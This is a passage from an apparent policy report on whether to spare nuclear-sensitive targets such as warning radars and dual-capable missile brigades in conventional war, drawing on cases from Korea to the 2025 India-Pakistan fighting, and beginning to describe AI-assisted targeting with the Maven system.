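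Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after the general publicly opposed the limits on the war. His replacement, General Matthew Ridgway, worked under a July 1951 directive, published by the State Department as *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Commander in Chief*. It barred attacks on Chinese or Soviet territory, and on the Yalu power plants, without the Joint Chiefs' approval. It also required air operations and surface ships to stay at least 12 miles from Soviet territory.

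The protected places inside Korea then became legitimate targets one at a time. The port of Rashin, near the Soviet border, had been off limits since September 1950. Ridgway asked for permission to bomb it because the enemy was stockpiling supplies there, according to a note to his telegram, *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs*. Truman agreed in August 1951, provided that crews bombed only when they could see the target, received thorough briefings on the borders and attracted no unusual publicity.

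The limit on bombing the Yalu power plants lasted longer. In November 1950 the Joint Chiefs thought China might be intervening partly to protect the plants, and suggested explicitly guaranteeing that UN forces would leave them alone. By March 1951 Dean Rusk, a senior State Department official, had told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that the department no longer valued the plants as a bargaining factor, according to Rusk's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*. Truman approved attacks on the plants in June 1952, and aircraft bombed the large Sui-ho plant four days later, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

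Two months later, General Mark Clark, Ridgway's successor, asked to bomb targets 10.7 miles from the Soviet Union, inside the 12-mile limit. Washington approved the raids as an exception and left the limit in place. It also gave the British a few days to object. A British diplomat, whom Allison quotes in *Memorandum of Conversation*, replied that "they look like good military targets".

The rule against attacking Chinese and Soviet territory stayed in force until the armistice, though some American fighter pilots later admitted chasing jets across the Yalu on purpose. The rule did not keep China out of the war, since about 80,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed into Korea by 1 November 1950, before the argument over the bridges began. The Soviet Union secretly sent pilots. Stalin restricted them to an area near their bases because a captured pilot would have proved Soviet involvement, as the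 National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* describes. The American limits may have helped keep this fight from becoming an open one, but Stalin's own caution would explain much of that result.

### Vietnam and the Gulf

China had its own atomic bomb by the time the United States began its long bombing campaign against North Vietnam, called Rolling Thunder, in March 1965. Parks (1982), in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, sets out the zones that President Johnson's administration drew:

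| Area | Limit |
|---|---|
| Chinese border, from Laos to longitude 106° east | Buffer zone 30 miles deep |
| Chinese border, from 106° east to the sea | Buffer zone 25 miles deep |
| Hanoi | White House approval for any target within 30 miles, and harder to get within 10 |
| Haiphong, the main port | White House approval for any target within 10 miles, and harder to get within 4 |

*Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, attributes these limits generally to fear that Chinese or Soviet forces would enter the war. But Parks, a military lawyer, says the circles around the two cities were mainly meant to reduce civilian casualties. The border buffer is therefore the better precedent for nuclear restraint.

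Fear of the larger powers also affected the choice of targets far from the border. Early in the campaign the Air Force could not attack surface-to-air missile sites, partly because the strikes might kill Soviet or Chinese technicians. After North Vietnam first shot down an American aircraft with one of these missiles, on 24 July 1965, Johnson allowed attacks on sites south of the 20th parallel that were firing. He kept Phuc Yen, the main base for North Vietnamese jets, off limits until October 1967, despite repeated requests from the Joint Chiefs.

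Some limits became stricter as orders passed down the chain of command. The White House told commanders to avoid targets in populated areas, and their subordinates turned this into a ban because they feared the consequences of an incident. Other limits loosened over time. In August 1967 Washington allowed strikes on roads and railways it had previously protected because they were close to China, according to the Virginia War Memorial's *This Day in History*. Time's *Racing the Monsoon* reported American bombing 18 miles from the border, well inside the original buffer. That week the United States lost 15 aircraft, two of them over China.

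China never openly joined the air war over North Vietnam, but it sent anti-aircraft and railway troops who helped keep the supply routes open. Washington and Beijing both had other reasons to avoid a repeat of Korea, so nobody can say how much the 30-mile buffer along the Chinese border contributed to limiting China's role. The buffer gave pilots a rule they could follow without knowing anything about the target, but there is no equivalent rule for a radar or missile brigade whose nuclear role appears only in an intelligence file.

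American commanders had much more freedom against Iraq in 1991 than in Vietnam, and Drake's *Rules of Defeat* traces much of the contrast to the rules of engagement their government imposed in each war. They still had a no-fire list, described in the Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress on the war. Intelligence analysts prepared it with help from the State Department, and it covered politically sensitive installations as well as religious, historical and archaeological sites. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the list is weak evidence about escalation. It does show that American forces used a single list for places protected for legal reasons and places protected for political ones, a mixture the Joint Chiefs tried to avoid in later instructions.

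### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two sites in Russia's strategic early-warning network, at Armavir in the south and at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. The drones damaged at least one antenna, according to Liang's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (2024). Acton's *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024) describes the damage at Armavir as severe. Ukrainian military intelligence carried out the Orsk attack with a drone that reportedly flew 1,800 kilometres, according to the Kyiv Independent's *WP*.

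The United States restricted Ukraine's use of American-supplied weapons for most strikes inside Russia, but Ukraine attacked Russian nuclear radar stations with its own drones. American officials told Kyiv afterward that they were concerned, according to *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024), a Washington Post story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News.

The two governments disagreed about what the radars were for. An American official told the Post that the sites had not supported Russia's war, and that Moscow might think its nuclear deterrent against the United States was under attack. A Ukrainian official replied in the same story that Russia used the radars to watch Ukrainian military activity. Both could be partly right, since the radars also provide conventional air defence, though the one at Armavir faced away from most of Ukraine.

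A restriction that one ally adopts does not bind another ally that chooses its own targets. In Korea, Washington could enforce its limits because the UN air forces answered to one command. Washington also listened to British objections because it needed British support. In 2024, Washington could refuse to provide weapons or intelligence, but it could not remove a radar from a Ukrainian target list.

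Ukraine and the United States also faced different risks. Russia's early-warning radars exist mainly to detect American missiles, so a mistaken Russian response might have hit the United States. Ukraine was fighting for its survival against daily missile attacks and had less reason to give up a useful target for the sake of nuclear stability between Moscow and Washington. The same difference could arise within NATO, where a frontline state under attack might accept a risk that its more distant allies would refuse.

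### India's strikes on Pakistani air bases

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly civilians, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. When India struck Pakistan on 7 May, it said it had deliberately avoided Pakistani military facilities. It abandoned this limit on 8 May, when it attacked air-defence radars, and on the night of 9 May it began hitting air bases.

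Gujarat Samachar's *How India's strategic attack at Nur Khan may have prompted US* names 11 sites that India reportedly attacked within three hours. It wrongly calls this the first time a country had damaged the air bases of a nuclear power, because Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases in December 2022. India's attack appears to be the largest of this kind by one nuclear power on another.

The dispute centres on Nur Khan, a base in Rawalpindi used by Pakistan's transport and refuelling aircraft. It lies a few kilometres from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The New York Times quoted a former American official who said that Pakistan's deepest fear was an attack that destroyed its nuclear command, and that India's missile could be read as a warning that India was able to do this. The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur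 Khan air base alarmed US* (2025), The Express Tribune (2025) in Pakistan and Gujarat Samachar in India all repeat this account, but they rely on the same Times report and so do not confirm it independently.

Indian accounts describe a conventional target. According to an analysis from the Centre for Air Power Studies (2025), an Indian think tank, strikes on command-and-control facilities at Nur Khan and Murid left Pakistan's air force unable to operate. That gives India a plausible military motive, but a Pakistani officer in Rawalpindi who learned that India had hit a command facility close to the nuclear headquarters could not have known that India meant to stop there.

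Rumours also spread that India had struck a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near the air base at Sargodha. A senior Indian air force officer denied it two days after the ceasefire, too late to reassure anyone during the fighting. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, found no sign of a radiation leak.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later described the strike as a nuclear near miss, saying that Pakistan's military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos cruise missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead (Outlook India, *Pakistan PM's Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*). Sanaullah had a political interest in making India look reckless, and he did not say that anyone had prepared a nuclear response. But the short warning time is credible because the missile is fast and the two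 countries are close together.

Other evidence suggests that Pakistan's leaders stayed well short of nuclear use. On 10 May, the defence minister said that no meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear weapons, was scheduled, after reports that the prime minister had called one. *Stability Under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) cites this statement in defending Pakistan's nuclear posture. The reports could have been a signal to Washington and Delhi, and the denial could have been meant to calm things once the signal had worked.

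Pakistan also refrained from firing its Babur cruise missiles throughout the fighting. According to War on the Rocks, it did so because all of them belong to the Strategic Plans Division, and preparing them could have looked like preparing for nuclear use. Pakistan has since created an Army Rocket Force Command, separate from the nuclear chain of command, so that it can fire long-range conventional missiles without sending the same signal. The change should make Pakistan's launches easier to interpret in a future war, though it removes one reason for Pakistan to hold back.

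American officials were trying to calm the crisis before the strike on Nur Khan. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had been telephoning both sides since 6 May, and Vice President J.D. Vance spoke to India's prime minister on 9 May. The strike increased their concern, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, which cites the Times. India maintains that it negotiated the ceasefire of 10 May directly with Pakistan. Neither account is evidence that India had accepted an outside limit on its choice of targets.

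The 1988 agreement on nuclear installations did not protect an air base or the headquarters near it. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls India's readiness to escalate on contested evidence structurally dangerous between nuclear powers, while many Indian analysts took the episode as proof that conventional war is possible despite Pakistan's nuclear threats. Saran (2025), a former Indian foreign secretary, writes that any conventional war between the two countries could lead to a nuclear exchange.

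### Ukraine's attack on the bomber bases

Three weeks later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched drones from trucks parked near several Russian air bases. The trucks looked like ordinary civilian vehicles. According to The Insider, Israel used the same tactic against Iran later that month.

The targets included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons but had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine for years. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10, and analysts using satellite images identified roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. Even by the lower estimates, the loss is serious because Russia no longer builds either type.

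The White House said that Ukraine had not told President Trump about the attack in advance. His envoy for Ukraine, Keith Kellogg, warned afterwards that attacking part of an opponent's nuclear forces raises risk. Washington had objected to the radar strikes a year earlier, but Ukraine went on to plan and carry out an attack on aircraft that can deliver nuclear weapons.

Russia's published nuclear policy gave it a possible pretext for a nuclear response. But its land-based missiles and submarines carry most of its strategic warheads, so losing a dozen bombers did not put its ability to retaliate in doubt. Russia responded with large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities.

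### Why the absence of nuclear use proves little

Iran's attack on the AN/FPS-132 early warning radar in Qatar is the clearest case from 2026. Iran struck the radar, at the American base at Al Udeid, on 28 February, according to TurDef's *Iran strikes AN/FPS-132 early warning radar in Qatar* (2026). TWZ reported that satellite images show a hit on at least one of its three arrays, and Al Jazeera later published closer photographs of the damage, according to The Aviationist (2026). The radar is part of the warning network for the Gulf, and the United States has other sensors that watch for missiles aimed at its own territory. Iran was already under American and Israeli attack and had no reason to respect an American limit.

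No country used a nuclear weapon after any of these strikes, but there are too few cases to show that the danger was small. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Ukrainian radar strikes, Nur Khan, the bomber attack and the Qatar radar were four independent events, each with a one-in-ten chance of leading to nuclear use. There would still be about a 66% chance that none of them did. Even if each had a one-in-two chance, the figure would be about 6%. Few specialists would put the risk of any of these strikes anywhere near one in two, but they would base that judgment on what they know about the governments involved, and the four peaceful outcomes add little to that knowledge.

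The cases also differ from a war between the United States and Russia or China. Neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so Moscow and Washington had little reason to fear that the attacker was blinding them before a nuclear strike. Russia would have had much more reason to fear this if the United States had knocked out the Armavir radar with missiles.

Of the four attackers, only India could have followed its conventional strikes with nuclear ones. The ceasefire came within a day of the attack on Nur Khan, so Pakistan's leaders never had to decide how to interpret a second week of such strikes.

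## Is sparing these targets worth the military cost?

Sparing a nuclear-sensitive target is probably worthwhile when the target mainly serves nuclear forces and the attacker can counter its conventional role another way. Restraint is much harder to justify for a dual-capable missile brigade that is firing at American ships. Past wars offer little guidance, because no nuclear power has yet spent weeks bombing another's warning systems or missile forces. The choice depends on how the enemy government would react, how much the attacker would gain from the strike, and whether the enemy could exploit the restraint.

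### The case for restraint

Much of the debate concerns "counterforce", meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. In *Two Myths about Counterforce*, Acton (2023) argues that the United States should stop aiming its nuclear weapons at China's and Russia's nuclear forces, command systems and leaders, and aim them at conventional forces and war-supporting industry instead.

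He starts by arguing that China and Russia can protect enough of their nuclear weapons that even a large American counterforce first strike would not meaningfully limit the damage to the United States. If an enemy had 300 warheads that could reach American cities and the strike destroyed 90 percent of them, the other 30 could still kill millions of people.

The threat of such an attack also adds to the fear that could lead Chinese or Russian leaders to use nuclear weapons first. Acton adds that Russia might even launch a large attack on American nuclear forces, and that in peacetime each of the three countries would keep building warheads in response to the others.

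Acton is writing about nuclear war plans, but much of his reasoning also applies to conventional strikes. Destroying a radar or some launchers with a few cruise missiles would do very little to protect American cities and could cause the same fear. The only real gain would be in the conventional war, but it could be large. Acton's proposal does not settle whether to spare the DF-26, because the missile is part of both China's conventional and nuclear forces.

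The danger is perhaps clearest in North Korea. Shawn Rostker describes its command system in Ahmed, Badu and colleagues' *On the Horizon* (2025), a volume from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Kim Jong Un controls nuclear weapons tightly in peacetime, but in a war he might quickly give subordinates authority to use them. If an American strike cut his communications, his commanders might think he was dead and carry out launch orders he had issued in advance. Sparing a buried communications cable could therefore prevent a nuclear attack on Seoul, even if the cable also carried orders to North Korea's artillery.

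### The case for striking

In the Atlantic Council brief *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue that analysts have greatly exaggerated these dangers. Instead of firing its nuclear weapons, a government that fears losing them can negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or move its missiles into tunnels. Firing a nuclear weapon at the United States would be worse than any of these options, because the United States could absorb the attack and respond with a devastating one.

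They don't think a limited nuclear strike would be much more attractive. Such a strike frightens an opponent mainly because more could follow, and a government that is losing its arsenal cannot convincingly threaten more strikes.

Kroenig and Massa also cite two past wars. In 1991 the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command network, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. In 1999 India used Mirage 2000 aircraft, which can carry nuclear bombs, against Pakistani forces, and the fighting stayed conventional. Kroenig and Massa conclude that the United States can keep dual-use systems on its target lists and should tell rivals to expect attacks on them in a major war. A government that finds this too dangerous can separate its nuclear forces from its conventional ones.

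This is a good answer to the claim that a frightened government would have sound reasons to fire its nuclear weapons. But some of the alternatives they list are themselves dangerous, because Washington could mistake them for preparations to attack. The argument also does little to address the case of a government that has lost its radars and then receives a false alarm, since leaders who believe that missiles are already on their way do not think they are starting a nuclear war.

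Kroenig and Massa concede that a state trying to protect vulnerable forces might raise the risk of an accident by putting weapons on alert or delegating the authority to launch them. They also accept that Russia could credibly threaten limited nuclear use, because enough of its weapons would survive for a larger attack.

Some of their premises have also weakened since 2021. They wrote that no nuclear-armed state planned to respond to a warning automatically or to delegate launch authority in advance, but in 2022 North Korea adopted a law that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. They also relied on China's lack of a robust early-warning system, which China has been working to build.

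Newer evidence gives them some support, though. In 2025 India hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, and both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as quoted in the Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The case is closer to a war between nuclear powers than Iraq in 1991 was, but the fighting lasted only four days.

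### Threatening a target without striking it

Advocates of counterforce want to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces and command systems, and want the enemy to know it. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, wrote with Keith Payne, John Harvey and Robert Soofer that authoritarian leaders in Moscow care most about military power, political control and possibly their own lives, so the United States must threaten these things to deter them. According to Acton, the Strategic Posture Commission, which Congress set up, also wants to target Russia's and China's leaders, the security services that keep them in power, and their nuclear and conventional forces.

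If the United States publicly promised not to strike these targets, a Chinese leader considering an invasion of Taiwan would know that his nuclear forces and command bunkers would be safe however the war went. That might make the invasion look less risky.

But such a threat works only while the enemy still has something to lose. If American aircraft destroy a command bunker in the first week of a war, Washington can no longer threaten it to discourage escalation in the second. Supporters of counterforce can therefore favour sparing such targets during a conventional war without contradicting themselves, as long as the President can lift the restriction, which the restricted target list allows.

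Supporters of counterforce could reply that waiting may make an attack useless, because mobile missiles will have left their garages and command staff will have moved to backup sites. This argument is strong for someone who thinks nuclear war is about to begin, but much weaker on the first day of a conventional war, when an early strike might create the danger it was meant to reduce.

### The sanctuary problem

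A restriction can also give an enemy a reason to mix its nuclear and conventional forces. Kroenig and Massa note that China may deliberately place conventional missiles near nuclear ones to discourage attacks on the conventional missiles. If the United States announced that it would never strike a brigade with a nuclear mission, China could give every DF-26 brigade a few nuclear warheads. About 300 launchers, most of which probably serve only conventional missions, would then be safe from attack while they fired at Guam.

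The United States faced a similar problem in Korea, where enemy jets attacked its aircraft and then escaped across the Yalu. The river was a fixed boundary, but an enemy could extend a sanctuary based on nuclear missions by assigning those missions to more of its units.

American commanders can reduce this incentive by keeping the restriction secret, since China cannot exploit a rule it does not know about. But a secret rule gives Beijing no reassurance. If the Americans avoid one brigade for several days, Chinese leaders may work out the rule anyway, or they may assume that the Americans failed to find the brigade.

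A narrower rule is more promising. The United States could spare warhead stores, strategic warning radars and the main links to nuclear units, but allow attacks on missile launchers once they join the conventional fighting. China would then gain much less by moving conventional weapons next to nuclear ones. Co-location is also risky for China, because it puts nuclear weapons near targets that American forces badly want to destroy, and Chinese commanders could not be sure that those forces would hold back.

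### A missile brigade and a radar in a war over Taiwan

Suppose China invades Taiwan, the United States intervenes, and American commanders find a DF-26 brigade and a large coastal radar on the Chinese mainland. The brigade has both conventional and nuclear missions. The radar helps Chinese air defences find American bombers and also warns Beijing of ballistic missile attack.

If China divided its 300 launchers and 550 missiles evenly among eight brigades, each would have about 37 launchers and 69 missiles. If a brigade fired one missile from each launcher before anyone could attack it, destroying it would prevent at most about 31 further launches. If American interceptors stopped two-thirds of those missiles, sparing the brigade would let about ten more reach their targets. Those ten could sink ships or close the runways on Guam, and could kill hundreds or thousands of people.

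The actual gain from an attack would probably be smaller. Crews hide mobile launchers, and coalition aircraft had little confirmed success hunting Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991. The brigade might also fire its remaining missiles before the Americans found most of its vehicles.

Sparing the brigade would lead to these losses, but it would also lower the risk that China mistook a US attack for an attempt to disarm it. Suppose 1,000 more Americans would die if the brigade were spared, and nuclear use would kill a million people. If we count only deaths, sparing the brigade is the better choice whenever attacking it would raise the chance of nuclear use by more than 0.1 percentage points.

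This calculation makes restraint look easier to justify than it is. Nobody can measure the risk to within one in a thousand, and the same reasoning would rule out almost any attack on the Chinese mainland. The calculation also leaves out what happens if the United States loses the war, or if a desperate American president considers nuclear weapons. But it shows why a commander can't dismiss the danger merely because nuclear use is unlikely.

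A brigade launcher that has just fired is empty, so destroying it before the crew reloads would almost certainly not destroy a nuclear warhead. China would still lose a vehicle that might have carried one later. But a rule that allowed attacks on launchers seen firing would avoid the most dangerous mistake, which is destroying a warhead, without making the brigade immune from attack.

The calculation is different for the radar. Suppose it can detect American bombers 400 kilometres away, while the remaining Chinese radars can detect them only 200 kilometres away. If the bombers fly at 900 kilometres an hour, the radar gives the defenders about 27 minutes of warning instead of 13. By sparing it, the United States could lose some aircraft and crews, or have to fire scarcer, longer-range missiles from farther away.

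American planners could instead fly around the area the radar covers, or attack the interceptor batteries that depend on it. China would find it much harder to replace its nuclear warning, and it may be moving towards a policy of launching its missiles based on that warning. The case for sparing the radar is therefore considerably stronger than the case for sparing launchers that are already firing.

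### Choosing among kinds of restriction

Frank Kuhn's essay in *On the Horizon* examines how American commanders could use their existing targeting procedures to prevent escalation. Kuhn, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, wants the Pentagon to study whether it could treat more nuclear-related targets as sensitive, and whether cyber attacks and other non-destructive methods could replace some bombs and missiles. He does not propose a general ban on striking them. His underlying principle is that if the United States crosses a line that could provoke escalation, it should do so deliberately.

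Kuhn also cites a 2018 text on the STAR process that covers certain cyber operations, including those likely to provoke significant retaliation against the United States. The Pentagon has therefore already written a test for a kind of escalation risk. Extending that test to the bombing of a warning radar would be a modest change to the text, although officers would still have to judge what counts as likely.

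Planners can choose among several kinds of restriction, which would affect the radar and the brigade differently:

| Restriction | Warning radar | Missile brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Preserves China's warning but leaves bombers exposed for longer | Protects nuclear launchers but leaves conventional ones free to fire |
| Delay | Gives diplomats time, but a later strike may cause more alarm if China has lost other sensors | Costly, because the brigade may fire most of its missiles early |
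| Non-destructive attack | Jamming could help the bombers but would also interrupt nuclear warning | Decoys and jamming could make missiles miss without harming a launcher |
| Case-by-case approval | Practical, because the radar does not move | Practical for a base or warhead store, but often too slow for a launcher on the road |

Kuhn notes that analysts often regard cyber operations as less escalatory than physical strikes. That is plausible for a missile brigade, because Chinese leaders could see that their launchers were intact. It is less convincing for a warning radar, because losing its function is dangerous even if the equipment is undamaged. Jamming might last only an hour, but officers in Beijing would not know that while it was happening.

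Case-by-case approval looks like the best general rule for fixed nuclear-sensitive targets. It avoids giving the enemy a guaranteed sanctuary, and it makes a senior official consider the nuclear risk before each strike. But Washington may approve strikes one at a time without noticing their combined effect. A President could reasonably agree to destroy one radar on Monday, another on Wednesday and a communications centre on Friday, and by the weekend China might have little early-warning capability left. Each approval decision should therefore consider the total damage to a system as well as the individual target.

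Kuhn considers the pace of an attack dangerous in itself. Coalition forces struck about 1,200 targets in the first 24 hours of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. An attack on that scale against China could make its leaders desperate, even if every target were conventional. Kuhn suggests studying limits on the speed and scope of operations, but accepts that any restriction may reduce military effectiveness. American forces prefer to strike quickly and in many places because this leaves the enemy less time to shoot back.

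American commanders already feel pressure both to spare nuclear forces and to counter an enemy's command and sensor systems. Kuhn quotes Dennis Blair, a former head of US Pacific Command, as saying that American planners take "extraordinary precautions" to avoid attacking any state's nuclear arsenal. But before taking over the successor command, Admiral Samuel Paparo told senators that countering those systems was his top priority. Both statements can be true, because a planner can avoid nuclear missiles and still destroy the radars and communications those missiles need.

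Washington could also try to explain its intentions. Kuhn suggests telling an enemy that strikes on its dual-capable weapons are meant to stop attacks on American forces, not to destroy its ability to retaliate. This might help if the two governments can still talk and the pattern of strikes supports the message. The enemy would still have reason to doubt it, because a government preparing a disarming attack would say the same thing.

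### The India-Pakistan agreement

Rivals might be able to agree in advance which places to leave alone. India and Pakistan did this for nuclear installations after a decade of fear that they would be attacked. After Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981, Pakistan worried that India would bomb its enrichment plants. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, recounts that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would retaliate against nuclear facilities in Mumbai.

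President Zia-ul-Haq and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their officials turned the promise into the 1988 agreement, which took effect in January 1991.

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces the agreement's three short articles. Each country promises not to undertake, encourage or take part in "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. Each must give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January, and whenever they change. The definition of nuclear installations names particular kinds of plant and also includes any other installation that holds nuclear material "in any form".

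The agreement between India and Pakistan has no exceptions for military use, unlike the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which protect nuclear power stations subject to exceptions. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) partly credits the agreement's survival to this narrow, simple promise. The two countries have exchanged lists of nuclear sites through several crises. They did so for the 35th consecutive year on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after their air forces fought each other (*India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites*).

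The agreement may also make a strike harder to order. Mehmood argues that military commanders now need permission from political leaders before attacking a listed site. He presumes that both armed forces load the sites' coordinates into their weapon systems as places not to hit, but he offers no public evidence of this.

The lists are secret, and neither country can inspect the other's sites to check whether its list is complete. On a plain reading, a building that contains warheads is covered because it holds nuclear material, but outsiders do not know whether either government lists its warhead stores. An airfield or missile base would be covered only if it held nuclear material.

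Pakistan has repeatedly rejected Indian proposals to extend the agreement to civilian and economic targets, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. Pakistan is the weaker conventional power and probably does not want to give up threats that help deter India. During the original negotiations, India refused a Pakistani clause on regular contacts, fearing Pakistan would use it to demand inspections. Mehmood suggests leaving the original text unchanged and adding a joint commission to settle disputes and a separate ban on cyber attacks against nuclear sites.

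In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that an Indian loitering munition might have accidentally hit the Kirana Hills during the 2025 fighting. India had denied striking the hills, a reported nuclear storage site. The munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, had been searching for radars near Sargodha and may have come down after failing to find one, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026).

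If Chauhan is right, India may not have broken the agreement, because the munition was not "aimed at" the site. That would do little to reassure a Pakistani officer who saw an explosion there. Chauhan's account would also mean that a list of coordinates cannot protect a place from a weapon that searches for its own target unless the weapon is also unable to fly or fall there.

### Could rivals protect secret command systems?

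An agreement like this works best for places that both sides can already find. A reactor is large and does not move, so giving its location to an enemy reveals little. But governments keep many of their command posts secret to help them survive. If China gave the United States a list of its underground command centres, Chinese leaders would have to trust American officers never to use it as a target list.

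Some critics make the same complaint about the 1988 agreement, saying that its lists could help an attacker plan a surprise strike. Mehmood finds that the lists do not create a dangerous level of vulnerability. The complaint would be much more serious for lists of hidden command posts, because the enemy may not already know their coordinates.

Large warning radars and warning satellites are better candidates. They are hard to hide, so the United States, Russia and China could promise not to attack a short list of them without revealing much. Each country would be safer if the others did not fear a blinding attack. A cap on the list, perhaps ten entries for each country, would also stop governments from declaring much of their air defences off limits.

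The main difficulty would be that these targets also have conventional uses. American commanders would not readily promise to spare a Chinese radar that was helping to shoot down their bombers, and China would be just as reluctant to spare American satellites that cue missile defences. The two countries might agree to protect only sensors that contribute little to conventional fighting, or to stop using protected sensors for it. But an American officer couldn't easily tell whether a Chinese radar was secretly passing data to an interceptor battery.

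Governments can also make more limited promises. Rostker suggests that the United States, South Korea and North Korea might pledge not to target leadership bunkers, or not to interfere with command communications in peacetime. Such a pledge wouldn't need a list of locations, and it might make Kim less likely to delegate launch authority at the start of a crisis. But South Korea would be reluctant to extend it to wartime, because its defence plans include killing North Korea's leaders in extreme circumstances.

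In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, written for SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest steps to ensure that uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and loitering munitions never carry nuclear weapons or attack nuclear infrastructure. These steps would cover the kind of accident Chauhan described, but a crewed bomber or a cruise missile could still destroy the same radar. Ukraine has used drones against Russian radars and bombers, and it would have little reason to give up one of its few ways of reaching them.

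The SIPRI researchers think states are unlikely to accept blanket bans on useful technology, so they also suggest rules for how armed forces behave. They point to Soviet-American agreements of 1972 and 1989 that set procedures for dangerous encounters. The 1989 agreement covered interference with the other side's command networks if it could harm people or equipment, but the agreement applied only in peacetime.

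An earlier Soviet-American agreement, from 1971, is closer to what a war would require. It obliges each government to notify the other immediately if it sees signs of interference with its missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China have no such agreement. One would not protect a radar from attack, but it would give Chinese officials an agreed reason to call Washington if they lost data from their warning systems. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI, which could also carry these calls.

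Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a formal agreement. During the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb bases in Manchuria, and Communist aircraft did not bomb American bases in Japan. Both sides could see the bases, and either could have retaliated for an attack. Rivals might also spare warning radars and satellites in a future war, but they are much less likely to spare hidden cables and bunkers, because an attacker may not know it has hit one.

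## How does AI speed up the choice of conventional targets?

AI speeds up targeting mainly by shortening the staff work between detecting an object and proposing it to a commander as a target. Software can search images and signals, gather reports about an object, rank it against others, suggest a weapon and draft parts of the target file. American officials say a person still makes the final decision, but they have not published how long that person spends on each target or how often they reject one.

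The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to find objects in drone video, and commanders now use it as a shared map for following a battle and planning attacks. In a letter seen by Reuters, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told senior officials on 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, that Maven would become a "program of record" by the end of September (*Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, Reuters via Free Malaysia Today, 2026). That status brings stable, long-term funding, so commands can build their procedures around the system. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office.

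Every regional command was already using Maven by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The war brought in many more users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that about 50,000 people used the system in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

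### One radar, from detection to approval

Suppose an enemy without nuclear weapons drives a truck-mounted air-defence radar into a valley, and an American command wants to destroy it. The example is invented, but the targeting steps follow what officials, Palantir and outside researchers have described.

A computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures of military equipment can search a satellite photograph, mark a shape as a probable radar and score the match. If the radar is on, aircraft may also pick up its signal. The software alerts an analyst, who looks at the picture and accepts or rejects the label. This probably saves analysts a lot of time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that in 2017 analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). But analysts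 who look only at what the model marks will miss any equipment it fails to mark. Whoever sets the minimum score for an alert therefore has to trade false alarms against missed radars.

The command may now hold a satellite image, a radar signal from a spot 300 metres away and a three-day-old report from an informant. Software compares their locations, times and descriptions, proposes that all three concern the same truck, and shows one object on the map. An analyst should check the match, because an error can make one truck appear as two targets or attach an old report to a new object. Outdated intelligence reportedly led to the American strike on a school at Minab on the first day of the war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports Stanley as saying that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems that commanders had to consult. During the campaign his teams connected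 new sources of signals intelligence, and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

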